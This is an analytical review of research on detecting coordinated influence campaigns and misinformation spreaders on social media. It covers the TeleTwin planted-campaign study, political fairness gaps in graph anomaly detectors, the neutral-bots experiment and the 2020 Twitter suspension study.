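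A low p for a single pair is weak evidence. Fewer than 1% of roughly 800,000 linked pairs had a p below 0.01, which is no more than chance would produce. Silva and colleagues therefore combine evidence by multiplying the p values across types of item and across an account's partners. For example, 0.04 for hashtags and 0.05 for reshares gives 0.002. The products are useful for ranking accounts, but they are not true probabilities because the pieces of evidence are not independent.

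They tested the rankings on nine operations that a platform had attributed to particular accounts. The best version had an average AUC of 0.75. Its AUC was almost perfect for a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 for the Cuban one. It was only 0.34 for one of the Iranian operations, where ordinary accounts tended to rank as more suspicious than the operation's own. These scores exclude accounts with too little activity to judge, about half of the 9,822 operation accounts.

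The null model does not account for topics or communities, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that some of the overlap the test finds may reflect shared interests. Suppose two members of a tenants' union each use ten hashtags. If they had picked them at random from 1,000 equally popular ones, the chance of sharing five or more would be less than one in 100 million. But if each had picked ten at random from the twenty hashtags that union members tend to use, they would share five on average. The test would rate the pair as highly suspicious, even if neither member knew what the other was posting.

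### Coordinated, fake and harmful

A similarity score measures neither whether accounts are genuine nor whether they do harm. Mannocci and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and their examples fill all four combinations:

| | Open about who they are | Fake or hidden identities |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmless | Activists, mutual support groups | Arab Spring protesters hiding from their governments |
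| Harmful | Organised hate groups | State-backed trolls |

Facebook's 2019 policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" applied only to operations in which fake accounts were central. In June 2020, teenagers used TikTok to organise mass bookings for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, which they did not plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as a violation, because the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. In 2021 the company added a policy on "coordinated social harm", which covers networks of mainly genuine users who organise to break its rules and cause harm.

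Outside researchers usually cannot tell which accounts are genuine. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) used tweets about the 2019 UK general election. Earlier work had labeled accounts in this dataset as coordinated if the similarity between them was in the top 1%. Di Marco and colleagues state that these labels identify coordinated behavior but not coordinated inauthentic behavior, because the data cannot establish authenticity. Their other datasets had evidence of inauthenticity because the platform had identified the accounts as part of state-backed operations.

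Looking for automation does not always help either. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) measured how much each account's behavior changed over time, and found smaller differences between operation accounts and ordinary ones in some Venezuelan and Ugandan campaigns. The paper notes that detection is especially difficult when a campaign employs real people.

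### Clusters in the pandemic

Such a search can reveal a political pattern, as it did in an early study of the pandemic. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, Yang, Pierri and colleagues (2020) looked for coordinated groups among accounts that shared links to 674 low-credibility sites between January and October 2020. They kept pairs of Twitter users with at least ten such tweets each and a similarity above 0.99, and pairs of Facebook pages or groups with at least five such posts each and a similarity above 0.95. They chose both similarity cut-offs by inspecting the results.

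The clusters were mostly right-leaning and centred on the United States, and consisted largely of accounts that mentioned Trump or his slogans. A few shared Russian state media or an Indian right-wing magazine. Yang and colleagues concluded that the clusters were probably coordinated and that a single organisation might control some of them. The best evidence of control by one organisation came from Facebook, where one cluster consisted of pages for radio stations owned by the same company, Salem Media Group. This ownership was openly visible, and the researchers described the pandemic's misinformation as overt rather than covert.

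The evidence about Twitter is weaker. If two users linked to the same listed site and to no other site on the list, their similarity is exactly 1. Ten strangers who each tweeted ten Breitbart articles would therefore form a perfect cluster. The Twitter clusters mostly shared the leading sites on the list, such as Breitbart and The Gateway Pundit, so at least some of them may have been just groups of loyal readers.

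The political leaning of the clusters also depends on which sites were on the list. The comparison left out well-rated newspapers, so it could not have detected a left-wing group that pushed the same ones in unison. The study shows which accounts shared the listed sites in near-identical proportions, but not whether the right coordinated more than the left.

### Eleven groups in the Israel-Hamas war

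Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, compared groups that shared false claims with groups that did not. They analysed 4.5 million tweets, nearly all from October 7 to December 15, 2023, and compared users by the accounts they retweeted and by their hashtags, links, words and images. They kept only the strongest one in 100,000 similarities and ignored clusters of fewer than six accounts. That left 11 groups containing 541 accounts. Only similarities in retweets and wording were strong enough to remain.

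GPT-5.2, a language model, then classified the 191 posts that at least five members of the same group had retweeted. It marked 12 as misleading, and one of the researchers checked those 12. The paper describes no such check of the other 179, so the model may have missed some. These are six of the 11 groups:

| Group | What its members mostly shared | Misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Khamenei | Posts from accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader | 6 |
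| DFRAC | Posts from an Indian fact-checking organisation | 5 |
| SoftWarNews | Posts from an Indonesian news account | 1 |
| Quaker ceasefire | One prepared text calling for restraint | 0 |
| Ahmadiyya | Peace messages from a Muslim community | 0 |
| Starlink | One text asking for internet access in Gaza | 0 |

All 12 misleading posts fell into three groups. Assigning the 12 misleading labels at random among the 191 posts would put them in three or fewer groups only 3.9% of the time. But another group repeatedly copied a text that made the same claim about a Gaza hospital as the Khamenei group. The copying group counts as having no misleading posts only because the researchers looked at retweets.

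The Quaker case is the hardest to judge. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation, had openly launched a campaign for a ceasefire. The accounts in this group all posted the same sentence with a link to the campaign, wrote almost nothing else of their own, and retweeted heavily. Elmas and colleagues say somebody might have used a network of bots, but they also describe the group as consistent with open organising. Supporters who clicked on a ready-made tweet and otherwise only retweeted would produce the same pattern.

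Toxic language would not have distinguished the groups that posted misleading content from those that didn't. The DFRAC group had five misleading posts but was less toxic than ordinary users, while the most toxic group, which promoted accounts affiliated with the Islamist organisation Hizb ut-Tahrir, had none.

The researchers also simulated suspending accounts. Removing the nine accounts that had retweeted the misleading posts most often eliminated 18.6% of the coordinated retweets of those posts, including every coordinated retweet of five of the posts. Choosing accounts by how often they had retweeted any of the 191 posts eliminated far fewer of these retweets, and even 30 suspensions did not fully suppress any misleading post, because the busiest accounts were mainly spreading advocacy.

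### TeleTwin: planting campaigns to count the mistakes

The researchers in these studies could not know exactly which accounts belonged to a campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem in *TeleTwin* by adding invented campaigns to a copy of real data, so they knew every member. They posted nothing on Telegram.

The real data are 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025. The researchers also built a simulation in which a language model played 100 of the channels. They ran the detectors in both settings. The error rates by political perspective come from the campaigns they planted among real messages.

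A typical campaign had ten fake channels. Each imitated a real channel's style and wrote ten ordinary posts a day, plus four promoting an invented story, such as one about a fictional relief group diverting aid convoys. In harder versions, the channels reworded the story, spread their posts over six hours, or mentioned a vaguer story only once a day.

Five detectors looked for identical text within an hour, the same link within an hour, posts in the same two-minute slots, similar wording, and similar meaning. The last uses embeddings of sentences and can match a Russian post with an English one. Except for timing, the detectors count the matching posts of two channels and correct for how much each channel publishes:

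tie = matching posts ÷ √(posts by one channel × posts by the other)

Ten matches between a channel with 100 posts and one with 400 give a tie of 10 ÷ 200 = 0.05. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Without the correction, large news channels outranked the fake ones because the news channels all covered the same events.

These are the AUCs for four of the 20 campaigns:

| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Timing | Wording | Meaning |
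|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded vague story, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague story in each channel's own voice, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Rewording and staggering the posts defeated the first three detectors. Matching posts by meaning found every campaign that posted four times a day, but in the last row, fewer than one of the ten highest-scoring channels was fake on average.

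Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign's channels, then counted the real channels it wrongly flagged. Matching by meaning flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for campaigns that posted four times a day, but 16.6% for the campaign in the last row. With about 195 real channels, that is roughly 32 real channels wrongly flagged for every eight fake ones caught.

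The mistakes were spread very unevenly across perspectives. The table shows the rates for that quiet campaign, in July 2025, and the rates the researchers give for matching by wording during the Iran-Israel war in June. A dash means they give no figure.

| Perspective of the real channels | Wrongly flagged by meaning, July | Wrongly flagged by wording, June |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% | – |
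| Aggregators of open-source reports | 29% | 56% |
| Iranian-aligned | 27% | – |
| Pro-Russian | 16% | – |
| Palestinian and Arab | 2% | 8% |
| Israeli | 0% | 62.5% |

The same Israeli channels had the lowest rate in one test and the highest in the other, so the errors do not consistently favour one side. Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to how similar the channels in a community are. Aggregators pass on the same agency reports, and state-aligned outlets repeat each other. The tests differ in both detector and month, so it is unclear whether the detector or the month made the Israeli channels look suspicious in June.

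These percentages are rough. Only eight channels were Israeli, so 62.5% means five, and the researchers assigned the perspectives themselves. The fake channels also based their ordinary posts on headlines that came mostly from Russian state outlets. A real channel that relayed the same headlines could have gained ties to the fake ones, which might have raised the rates for pro-Russian and similar channels.

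The thresholds also depend on information a platform would not have. To set a detector to catch 80% of a campaign, the platform would already need to know the campaign's members, and a threshold that suits a loud campaign would miss a quiet one.

Every detector failed in the simulation. Matching by meaning had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, and catching 80% of the campaign meant flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels. The channels played by the language model posted such similar text that their median score was about 40 times that of the real channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that detection could also get harder on real platforms as people write more of their posts with AI.

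When ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's reworded posts, 15 of them in each of two runs began to publish the invented story in their own posts. The detector flagged 11 of those 15, or 73%, compared with about half of the other channels. The true gap may be smaller, because the other channels include 20 for which the simulation replayed real messages, which are less alike than simulated ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest that separating a campaign from the channels it has persuaded will take other evidence, such as an account's history and who influenced whom.

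## Do these detectors flag one political side more than the other?

In TeleTwin, the wrong flags fell more heavily on some political perspectives than on others, though not always on the same ones. Researchers commonly use two definitions of equal treatment to test whether detectors treat individual users unequally. Statistical parity means a detector flags the same share of each group. Equalised odds means its recall and false positive rate are the same for each group.

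### Equal error rates and unequal flags

Suppose groups X and Y have 10,000 accounts each, and 10% of X and 2% of Y are spreaders. A detector has 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate in both groups.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Spreaders | 1,000 | 200 |
| Spreaders flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Non-spreaders flagged | 450 | 490 |
| All flagged accounts | 1,250 | 650 |
| Share of flags that are right | 64% | 25% |

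The detector satisfies equalised odds but fails statistical parity, because it flags 12.5% of X and 6.5% of Y. People in X can complain that it flags them almost twice as often, and people in Y that about 75% of the flags in their group are wrong, compared with 36% in X.

Setting a separate threshold for each group would not satisfy everyone. If the detector flagged 1,250 accounts in Y and caught the same 160 spreaders, it would wrongly flag 1,090 non-spreaders, a false positive rate of 11%. For 64% of its flags in Y to be correct, it could wrongly flag only 90 accounts there, a rate of 0.9%, while non-spreaders in X still faced a rate of 5%.

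### Two graphs with political labels

To measure these gaps on real users, researchers need a graph that records links, spreader labels and political leanings. Existing datasets lacked at least one of the three or used artificial links, so Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024) built two new graphs in *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*.

The Twitter graph has 47,712 accounts and 468,697 follow links. The accounts come from an earlier collection of people who had tweeted misinformation about COVID-19. The Reddit graph has 9,892 users and about 1.2 million links. The researchers chose the users at random from people who had posted in 110 forums about politics. They linked two users if they posted in the same forum within 24 hours of each other, reasoning that such users probably know of each other's posts or share an interest. But a conservative and a socialist who argue in r/politics on the same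 afternoon also get a link, so Reddit links are weaker evidence of agreement than follows or reshares.

The labels are based on the site lists from FACTOID, the Reddit dataset in which 92% of right-leaning users were labelled as spreaders. A user counts as a spreader if they posted more links to misinformation sites than to real-news sites. They count as right-leaning if they posted more links to right-leaning sites than to left-leaning ones, and left-leaning if they did the opposite. The lists have 777 right-leaning sites and 142 left-leaning ones.

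This rule is more lenient than FACTOID's own for anyone who mostly links to listed real-news sites. But it counts accurate partisan outlets as neither real news nor misinformation, so someone who links to such outlets 50 times and to a misinformation site once is labeled a spreader, because they have one misinformation link and no real-news links.

Spreaders make up 13.7% of the Reddit users and 6.7% of the Twitter accounts. Being right-leaning correlates strongly with being a spreader, at a reported 0.80 on Reddit and 0.90 on Twitter. Neo and colleagues point out that a detector could look accurate on this data just by guessing from people's politics.

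They also checked the leaning labels by hand. Annotators read 1,000 Reddit posts and judged whether the poster supported the politics of the linked site. In 99.6% of cases, most annotators said yes. This is strong evidence that Reddit users rarely link to partisan sites to attack them, but the check did not cover the spreader labels.

### How an anomaly detector scores an account

The detectors in this study learn without labels. They find anomalies, meaning accounts that differ from most others, and treat these as the spreaders.

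DOMINANT, one of the four main detectors in the study, is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It uses graph convolution to compress an account's features and its neighbours' features into a short list of numbers, then reconstructs the features and the links from that list. Accounts that it reconstructs badly get a high score.

Suppose an account's features are 0.9 and 0.1, and the detector rebuilds them as 0.3 and 0.4. The feature error is (0.9 − 0.3)² + (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.45. The detector also predicts links to three other accounts, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, but the account is linked only to the first and third. The link error is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.2)² + (1 − 0.1)² = 1.01. If the two errors are weighted equally, the account's score is their average, 0.73. The detector scores every account this way and flags those with the highest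 scores.

The other three detectors use variations of the same idea. CONAD adds artificial anomalies to the graph and trains the network to recognise them. CoLA learns to tell whether an account fits a sample of its neighbourhood, and VGOD uses the variance among an account's neighbours.

These scores don't measure whether a post is true, and an account can get a high score because it belongs to a small group. Suppose 87 accounts have the feature 0, 13 have the feature 1, and the network must give every account the same value when it rebuilds the feature. The value that minimises the total squared error is 0.13, which leaves an error of 0.13² = 0.017 for each account in the large group and 0.87² = 0.757 for each account in the small one, about 45 times as much. Real autoencoders are far more flexible, but Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level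 Graph Anomaly Detection*, warn of the same problem: a small group contributes little to the training objective, so the network may represent its members poorly and flag too many of them.

### Accuracy and gaps

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reran the same four detectors on both graphs in *Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement*, and the table shows their results. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of spreaders, which is 6.7% on Twitter and 13.7% on Reddit. The gaps are differences in percentage points between right-leaning and left-leaning users.

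| Graph | Detector | AUC | AUPRC | Gap in share flagged | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | CoLA | 0.44 | 5.2% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Twitter | CONAD | 0.56 | 8.8% | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Twitter | DOMINANT | 0.56 | 8.9% | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Twitter | VGOD | 0.74 | 16.0% | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| Reddit | CoLA | 0.45 | 17.9% | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Reddit | CONAD | 0.61 | 20.0% | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Reddit | DOMINANT | 0.61 | 20.0% | 13.2 | 5.6 |
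| Reddit | VGOD | 0.72 | 39.4% | 42.5 | 46.8 |

Most of these detectors are poor at finding spreaders. CoLA's AUC is below chance on both graphs, perhaps because spreaders don't stand out among neighbours who are also spreaders. VGOD is the only one that does reasonably well, and it has by far the largest gaps between the political sides.

CoLA flags people almost at random, which gives it little chance to treat two groups differently, so its small gaps are weak evidence that it is fair. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of credit card users, where they planted the anomalies themselves and compared age groups. DOMINANT had an AUC of 0.59 and a recall gap of 13 points, while the more accurate DONE had an AUC of 0.86 and a gap of 29 points. They did not test their detectors on the Twitter or Reddit graph.

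The original Reddit results from Neo and colleagues agree closely with the rerun, except for CoLA. For CoLA, they report an AUPRC of 3.2% and a recall gap of 17.7 points. But when 13.7% of users are spreaders, even a detector that ranked every spreader last would have an AUPRC of about 7%. The reported recall gap is very close to CoLA's AUPRC in the rerun, so the paper probably has these two figures in the wrong rows.

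The mix-up affects one of the paper's conclusions. The Reddit features include each user's political leaning, and Neo and colleagues tested the detectors without it. CoLA's recall gap seemed to fall from 17.7 points to 3.5, which they took as a sign that CoLA relied heavily on the leaning. If 17.7 is the misplaced AUPRC, CoLA's gap probably hardly changed, like those of the other detectors, such as VGOD, whose gap went from 47.2 to 47.1. Even without the leaning, the data still reveals people's politics, because the features include an average of everything a user has posted.

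Recall on Twitter differed by gender and age as well as by politics. The researchers used software to estimate the gender and age of each account's owner. VGOD's recall gap was 11.1 points by politics, 11.0 by gender and 5.5 by age. For CONAD, the gaps were 4.4, 3.0 and 3.6 points.

### Which side has the higher rate?

Both papers give the gaps as absolute values, without a direction. For VGOD on Reddit, the direction follows from the sizes of the groups. The political group with only 13% of the users must be the right-leaning one, because right-leaning users could not be so strongly associated with spreading if they were 87% of users and only 14% of users were spreaders.

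VGOD almost certainly flagged right-leaning users more often than left-leaning users. The two rates differed by 42.5 points, and left-leaning users make up 87% of the graph. If VGOD had flagged left-leaning users more often, it would have flagged at least 0.87 × 42.5 = 37% of all users, whereas an anomaly detector normally flags a small minority. The other detectors had smaller gaps, and either group could have been flagged more often.

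A good detector would flag right-leaning users more often on this data, because many more of them are labeled as spreaders. A perfect detector would have an even larger gap than VGOD in the share of users flagged, but no gap in recall. VGOD's recall gap of about 47 points is therefore clearer evidence of unequal errors than its gap in the share flagged.

Neo and colleagues conclude that misinformation among right-leaning users is currently difficult to detect. The absolute gaps do not support this conclusion because they do not show which side had the lower recall.

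Equalised odds also requires similar false positive rates on both sides, which the papers don't compare. Neo and colleagues call their recall gap "equality of odds", and Chang and colleagues use an equivalent measure, but neither includes the false positive rate. We therefore can't tell from the published gaps whether VGOD wrongly flags more non-spreaders on the right than on the left.

The table shows two invented sets of error rates that fit the Reddit results equally well. Both assume that 85% of right-leaning users and 3% of left-leaning users are spreaders, which is what an ordinary correlation of 0.80 would imply.

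| | Equal false positive rates | Unequal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, right-leaning | 54% | 50% |
| Recall, left-leaning | 7% | 3% |
| False positive rate, right-leaning | 4% | 28% |
| False positive rate, left-leaning | 4% | 4% |
| Gap in share flagged | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Gap in recall | 47 | 47 |

In one column, left-leaning and right-leaning non-spreaders are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, while in the other, right-leaning non-spreaders are seven times as likely as left-leaning ones. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart even with the full results, because with these shares the Reddit graph would have only about 190 right-leaning non-spreaders.

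The 85% and 3% are uncertain because the 0.80 for Reddit may not be an ordinary correlation. The 0.90 that Neo and colleagues report for Twitter cannot be one, since an ordinary correlation could not exceed about 0.72 with groups of that size.

Neo and colleagues warn that wrongly treating minority groups as misinformation spreaders can strengthen stereotypes and deepen divisions. They test whether people's politics and misinformation are correlated in their data and whether any such correlation biases the detectors' results, but they say they do not mean to suggest that politics and misinformation are directly linked.

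### How links could spread a flag

Most fairness measures assume that each case is independent of the others, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). Linked accounts are not independent, because people tend to connect with others like themselves (homophily). A detector that uses links could therefore make more mistakes about one group even if both groups behave identically.

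In this example, a simple rule flags an account when enough of its neighbours are spreaders. Spreaders make up 30% of the accounts in one cluster and 5% in another, and each account's neighbours are drawn at random from its own cluster. The table gives the chance that the rule flags someone who has never shared misinformation.

| Spreaders in the cluster | Share of neighbours needed for a flag | With 10 neighbours | With 100 neighbours |
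|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 62% | 89% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 25% | 1% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 50% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

With a cut-off of 25%, a non-spreader with ten neighbours has a 62% chance of being flagged in the first cluster and a 1% chance in the second, solely because of whom they are connected to.

In a denser cluster, each member has more neighbours, and their score moves closer to the cluster average, here 30%. A cut-off below 30% then flags nearly everyone, including the non-spreaders, while a cut-off well above 30% flags almost no one, even among the spreaders. Density alone therefore does not determine who the mistakes harm.

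Real detectors also use what an account has posted, which should reduce this effect. The effect could still be stronger on the right if people there differ more from their neighbours. *Friends as Sensors* found that right-leaning media on X varied widely in quality, particularly when people retweeted it, while left-leaning media scored consistently high. If the people who share right-leaning media vary as much, their cluster's average is a worse guide to any one of them.

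Communities that differ in how much misinformation they share also tend to differ in their politics. *OSINT or BULLSHINT?* (2025) studied tweets about the war in Ukraine by people who analyse publicly available information. It grouped users by whom they retweeted and mentioned, and the groups differed in both partisanship and misinformation. A detector that learns which community somebody belongs to therefore also learns something about their politics. The high- and low-misinformation groups were less clearly separated in a more complex graph built from features of tweets and users.

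### What happens to accounts with unusual neighbours

Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, studied mathematically how a graph neural network can favour one group. In political terms, their model assumes training data in which every spreader is right-leaning and every non-spreader is left-leaning. The trained network then meets two new accounts, neither of which is a spreader, one on each side. On average, it scores the left-leaning account more strongly as a non-spreader, by

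gap = (k ÷ n) × s² ÷ (l² + s²) × [1 + d(2m − 1)] ÷ [1 + d(2h − 1)]

Here k ÷ n is the share of non-spreaders in the training data. The symbols l and s measure how clearly an account's features reveal whether it is a spreader and which political side it is on. Each new account has d neighbours, of which a share m resemble it, and h is the same share across the whole graph.

Suppose half the training accounts are non-spreaders, l and s are equal, h is 0.8, and both accounts have ten neighbours. If m is also 0.8, the gap is 0.25. If all ten neighbours resemble the account, the gap rises to 0.39, because the political signal adds up across the neighbours. The right-leaning account is then worse off even though its neighbours are not spreaders either. If m falls to 0.45, the gap disappears, and below that the right-leaning account is better off.

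Loveland and Koutra interpret the formula as showing that treatment diverges when an account's neighbourhood differs from the norm. But the formula also gives a gap for an account with typical neighbours, because politics is correlated with the label in the training data.

Their experiments on real networks support the idea that neighbourhoods matter. Unfairness, measured as the gap in statistical parity, increased by up to 24%. It increased most when the test accounts' neighbourhoods were unlike those in the training data, and when an account, such as a non-spreader surrounded by spreaders, differed from most of its neighbours in a network where most people link to similar accounts.

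One of their datasets involves an actual penalty. The task is to predict which of 11,758 workers the crowdsourcing platform Toloka banned. The researchers compared workers whose main language is English with the rest. None of their datasets covers politics, though, and statistical parity does not measure how many people are wrongly flagged.

Detectors can have a political gap without using links. On the political graphs, Neo and colleagues also ran several detectors that use only an account's features. On Reddit, isolation forest, which looks for accounts that random splits of the data quickly separate from the rest, had an AUC of 0.58 and a recall gap of 9.5 points. Three other detectors without links had gaps between 8.8 and 9.8 points. DOMINANT and CONAD, which use links, had slightly higher AUCs and smaller gaps of 5.7 and 5.5 points, so links did not make the gap larger in this comparison.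 VGOD also uses links and has a much larger gap, but it finds spreaders much better too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the links.

### The neutral bots

A person's position in the network may depend on a single early choice. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2020), Chen, Pacheco and colleagues tested this with 15 automated Twitter accounts that ran from July 10 to December 1, 2019. All the bots used the same program, which picked actions such as tweeting, liking, following and replying at random and could not recognise political content.

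The bots differed only in the first account they followed. There were five groups of three bots, and each group started with one popular news source, from the left, center-left, center, center-right or right. The source for the right was Breitbart News.

After five months, the accounts around the bots that started on the right were more densely connected to one another than those around the bots that started in the center (p = 0.001) or on the left (p = 0.019). The difference in density between left and center was not quite significant (p = 0.055). Almost 15% of the links in the right-starting bots' timelines came from low-credibility sources, significantly more than in any other group. The researchers left Breitbart off their list of such sources to avoid biasing the result, so links to it did not count toward the 15%.

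The bots that started on the right stayed there and began to post right-leaning content, while those that started on the left drifted toward the center. Two bots in the middle groups changed sides, one of them after it happened to follow CNN.

The researchers found no strong or consistent sign that Twitter's ranking of the news feed caused any of this. They compared the politics of what each bot's friends posted with the politics of what appeared in its timeline, and the differences were mostly small. The larger differences included timelines that were closer to the center than friends' posts for right-starting bots, judged by hashtags, and timelines that were further left than friends' posts for center-starting bots, judged by links.

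Each group in the experiment had only three bots, all starting from the same source, so the results cannot separate the effect of Breitbart's politics from anything else about its audience. The researchers checked a few such factors. An initial source's popularity among politically similar accounts affected how many followers a bot gained, but they found no significant relationship between the source's popularity and how tightly a bot's friends and followers clustered.

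Some detection rules would probably flag these bots. If a right-starting bot reshared 100 random links from its timeline, about 15 would go to low-credibility sites. FACTOID's two-link rule would then label the bot a spreader if those sites were on FACTOID's list. The label would be accurate in that the bot did share the links, even though it had no political preference or intention to mislead.

The researchers did not run a detector on the bots, so it remains a hypothesis that denser conservative communities lead detectors to wrongly flag conservatives more often. TeleTwin comes closest to measuring this, but its detectors compared posts instead of follows.

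### Classifiers of news articles

Political gaps also appear in systems that judge articles by their wording, without using links. *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2022) audited five such systems on 102,000 articles from 24 news sites, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Articles counted as real or fake based on NewsGuard's rating of the site.

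The classifiers were about equally accurate on both sides, with differences below four percentage points that favoured the left in some cases and the right in others. But they were 16 to 25 points less likely to rate a right-leaning article as real than a left-leaning one. Right-leaning articles were 0.60 to 0.74 times as likely as left-leaning ones to be rated real, below the 0.8 minimum that the researchers take from US discrimination law.

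The researchers suggest that skewed labels may be one cause. Among articles from their list of sites, about 71% of the left-leaning ones and 39% of the right-leaning ones are labeled "real". A classifier that reproduced every label would therefore have a 32-point gap between the two sides, larger than that of any of the five classifiers.

Most of the skew in the labels comes from two sites, the Drudge Report and Instapundit, which mostly link to stories published elsewhere. They supply 87% of the right-leaning articles labeled "fake". Without them, about 83% of the right-leaning articles would be labeled real, compared with 71% of the left-leaning ones. The gap therefore depends heavily on whether the data include sites like these, and on how much they publish.

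A 2023 follow-up by the same group, *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, tested how well a site's rating describes its individual articles. The researchers took 250 articles from each of four groups (left real, left fake, right real and right fake). Two trained coders rated each article's leaning and accuracy, without seeing the source when they judged its leaning. After they removed articles that were neutral, unrelated to US politics or impossible to judge, 706 remained.

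The site's political label was a decent guide to an article's leaning, but its credibility label was only slightly more reliable than chance. The sample covers only ten days in February 2018 and, because it is balanced, contains far more articles from low-rated sites than most people see. Still, it suggests that Neo and colleagues, who confirmed the political leaning of Reddit links by hand, checked the label that was more likely to be right.

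## Is the difference bias in the system or a difference in behaviour?

Conservatives in the United States have long complained that social media companies punish them more than liberals. This could be true without any bias by the companies, because a platform that applies one rule to everybody will punish one side more if that side breaks the rule more often. The best-known study of this question compares what people shared on Twitter before the 2020 election with what later happened to their accounts.

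### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes the study, which Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues published in *Nature*. They started with 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew 9,000 of them at random, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded what these users posted in the month before the election, and nine months later they checked which accounts still existed.

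By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, so Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended.

The researchers then measured the quality of the news each group had shared. They took the 20 news sites with the most traffic in each of three categories (mainstream, hyperpartisan and fake news), and eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each of the 60 sites was. Because many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, a politically balanced panel of 970 ordinary Americans also rated the sites. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the panel gave fairly high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail as well as The New York Times, and very low ones to sites such as Before It's News.

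The median Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter, according to the panel's ratings. Trump supporters still shared far more of these links when the researchers counted only the ratings of the panel's Republicans. This is the most persuasive part of the study, since a liberal bias among the raters cannot explain a gap that also appears in the Republicans' ratings.

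The researchers found the same pattern in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023. These include the Facebook activity of survey respondents in 2016, the Twitter activity of other respondents in 2018, and a 16-country survey experiment in which conservatives shared more false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did.

### How a neutral rule produces a gap

The researchers also simulated enforcement policies based only on behavior, not politics. Rand explains in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025) that these policies would still have suspended Trump supporters at much higher rates.

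Suppose every link to a low-quality site carries a 1% chance of suspension, whoever posts it. Someone who posts five such links has a 4.9% chance of being suspended, and someone who posts 20 has an 18.2% chance. A fourfold difference in sharing therefore produces nearly a fourfold difference in suspensions.

Other neutral rules would produce very different gaps. Suppose instead that a platform suspends anyone with ten or more low-quality links, and that users on one side average eight while those on the other average two. If the counts vary at random around those averages (a Poisson distribution), the rule suspends about 28% of the first group and fewer than one in 10,000 of the second. The size of a gap is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule behind it was fair.

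### What the suspension data leave open

The researchers did not know why Twitter suspended any of the accounts, and they acknowledge that the 4.4 ratio need not mean that politics caused the suspensions.

Twitter also suspended people for reasons unrelated to news quality. *Examining Factors Associated with Twitter Account Suspension* (2021) compared users suspended around the same election with a similar number who weren't. The suspended users tweeted more, had newer accounts and fewer followers, and used more curse words and more hashtags that attacked people. Twitter also removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy movement after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, as David Broniatowski notes in Jackson's collection. Those accounts mostly shared right-wing content, and Twitter removed them during the nine months the study covered.

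Some of the Trump supporters may therefore have lost their accounts for abuse or for belonging to QAnon. Rules against either can also be politically neutral, but the simulations modelled rules against sharing low-quality news. They show that a neutral policy could have produced a large gap, but not that Twitter followed one.

The table gives two invented policies that both reproduce the real suspension rates, assuming that half of the Trump supporters and a tenth of the Biden supporters share a lot of low-quality news.

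| Group | Suspended under one rule for all | Suspended under a rule harsher on Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters who share a lot of low-quality news | 38.5% | 30% |
| Trump supporters who share little | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| Biden supporters who share a lot of low-quality news | 38.5% | 30% |
| Biden supporters who share little | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| All Trump supporters | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| All Biden supporters | 4.5% | 4.5% |

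Under the harsher policy, a Trump supporter who shares little low-quality news is more than five times as likely to be suspended as a Biden supporter who does the same. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a caption from the Nature paper stating that political orientation is "not a unique predictor" of suspension. That would be true under both policies, because sharing a lot of low-quality news also raises the risk of suspension.

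### Notes that both sides accept

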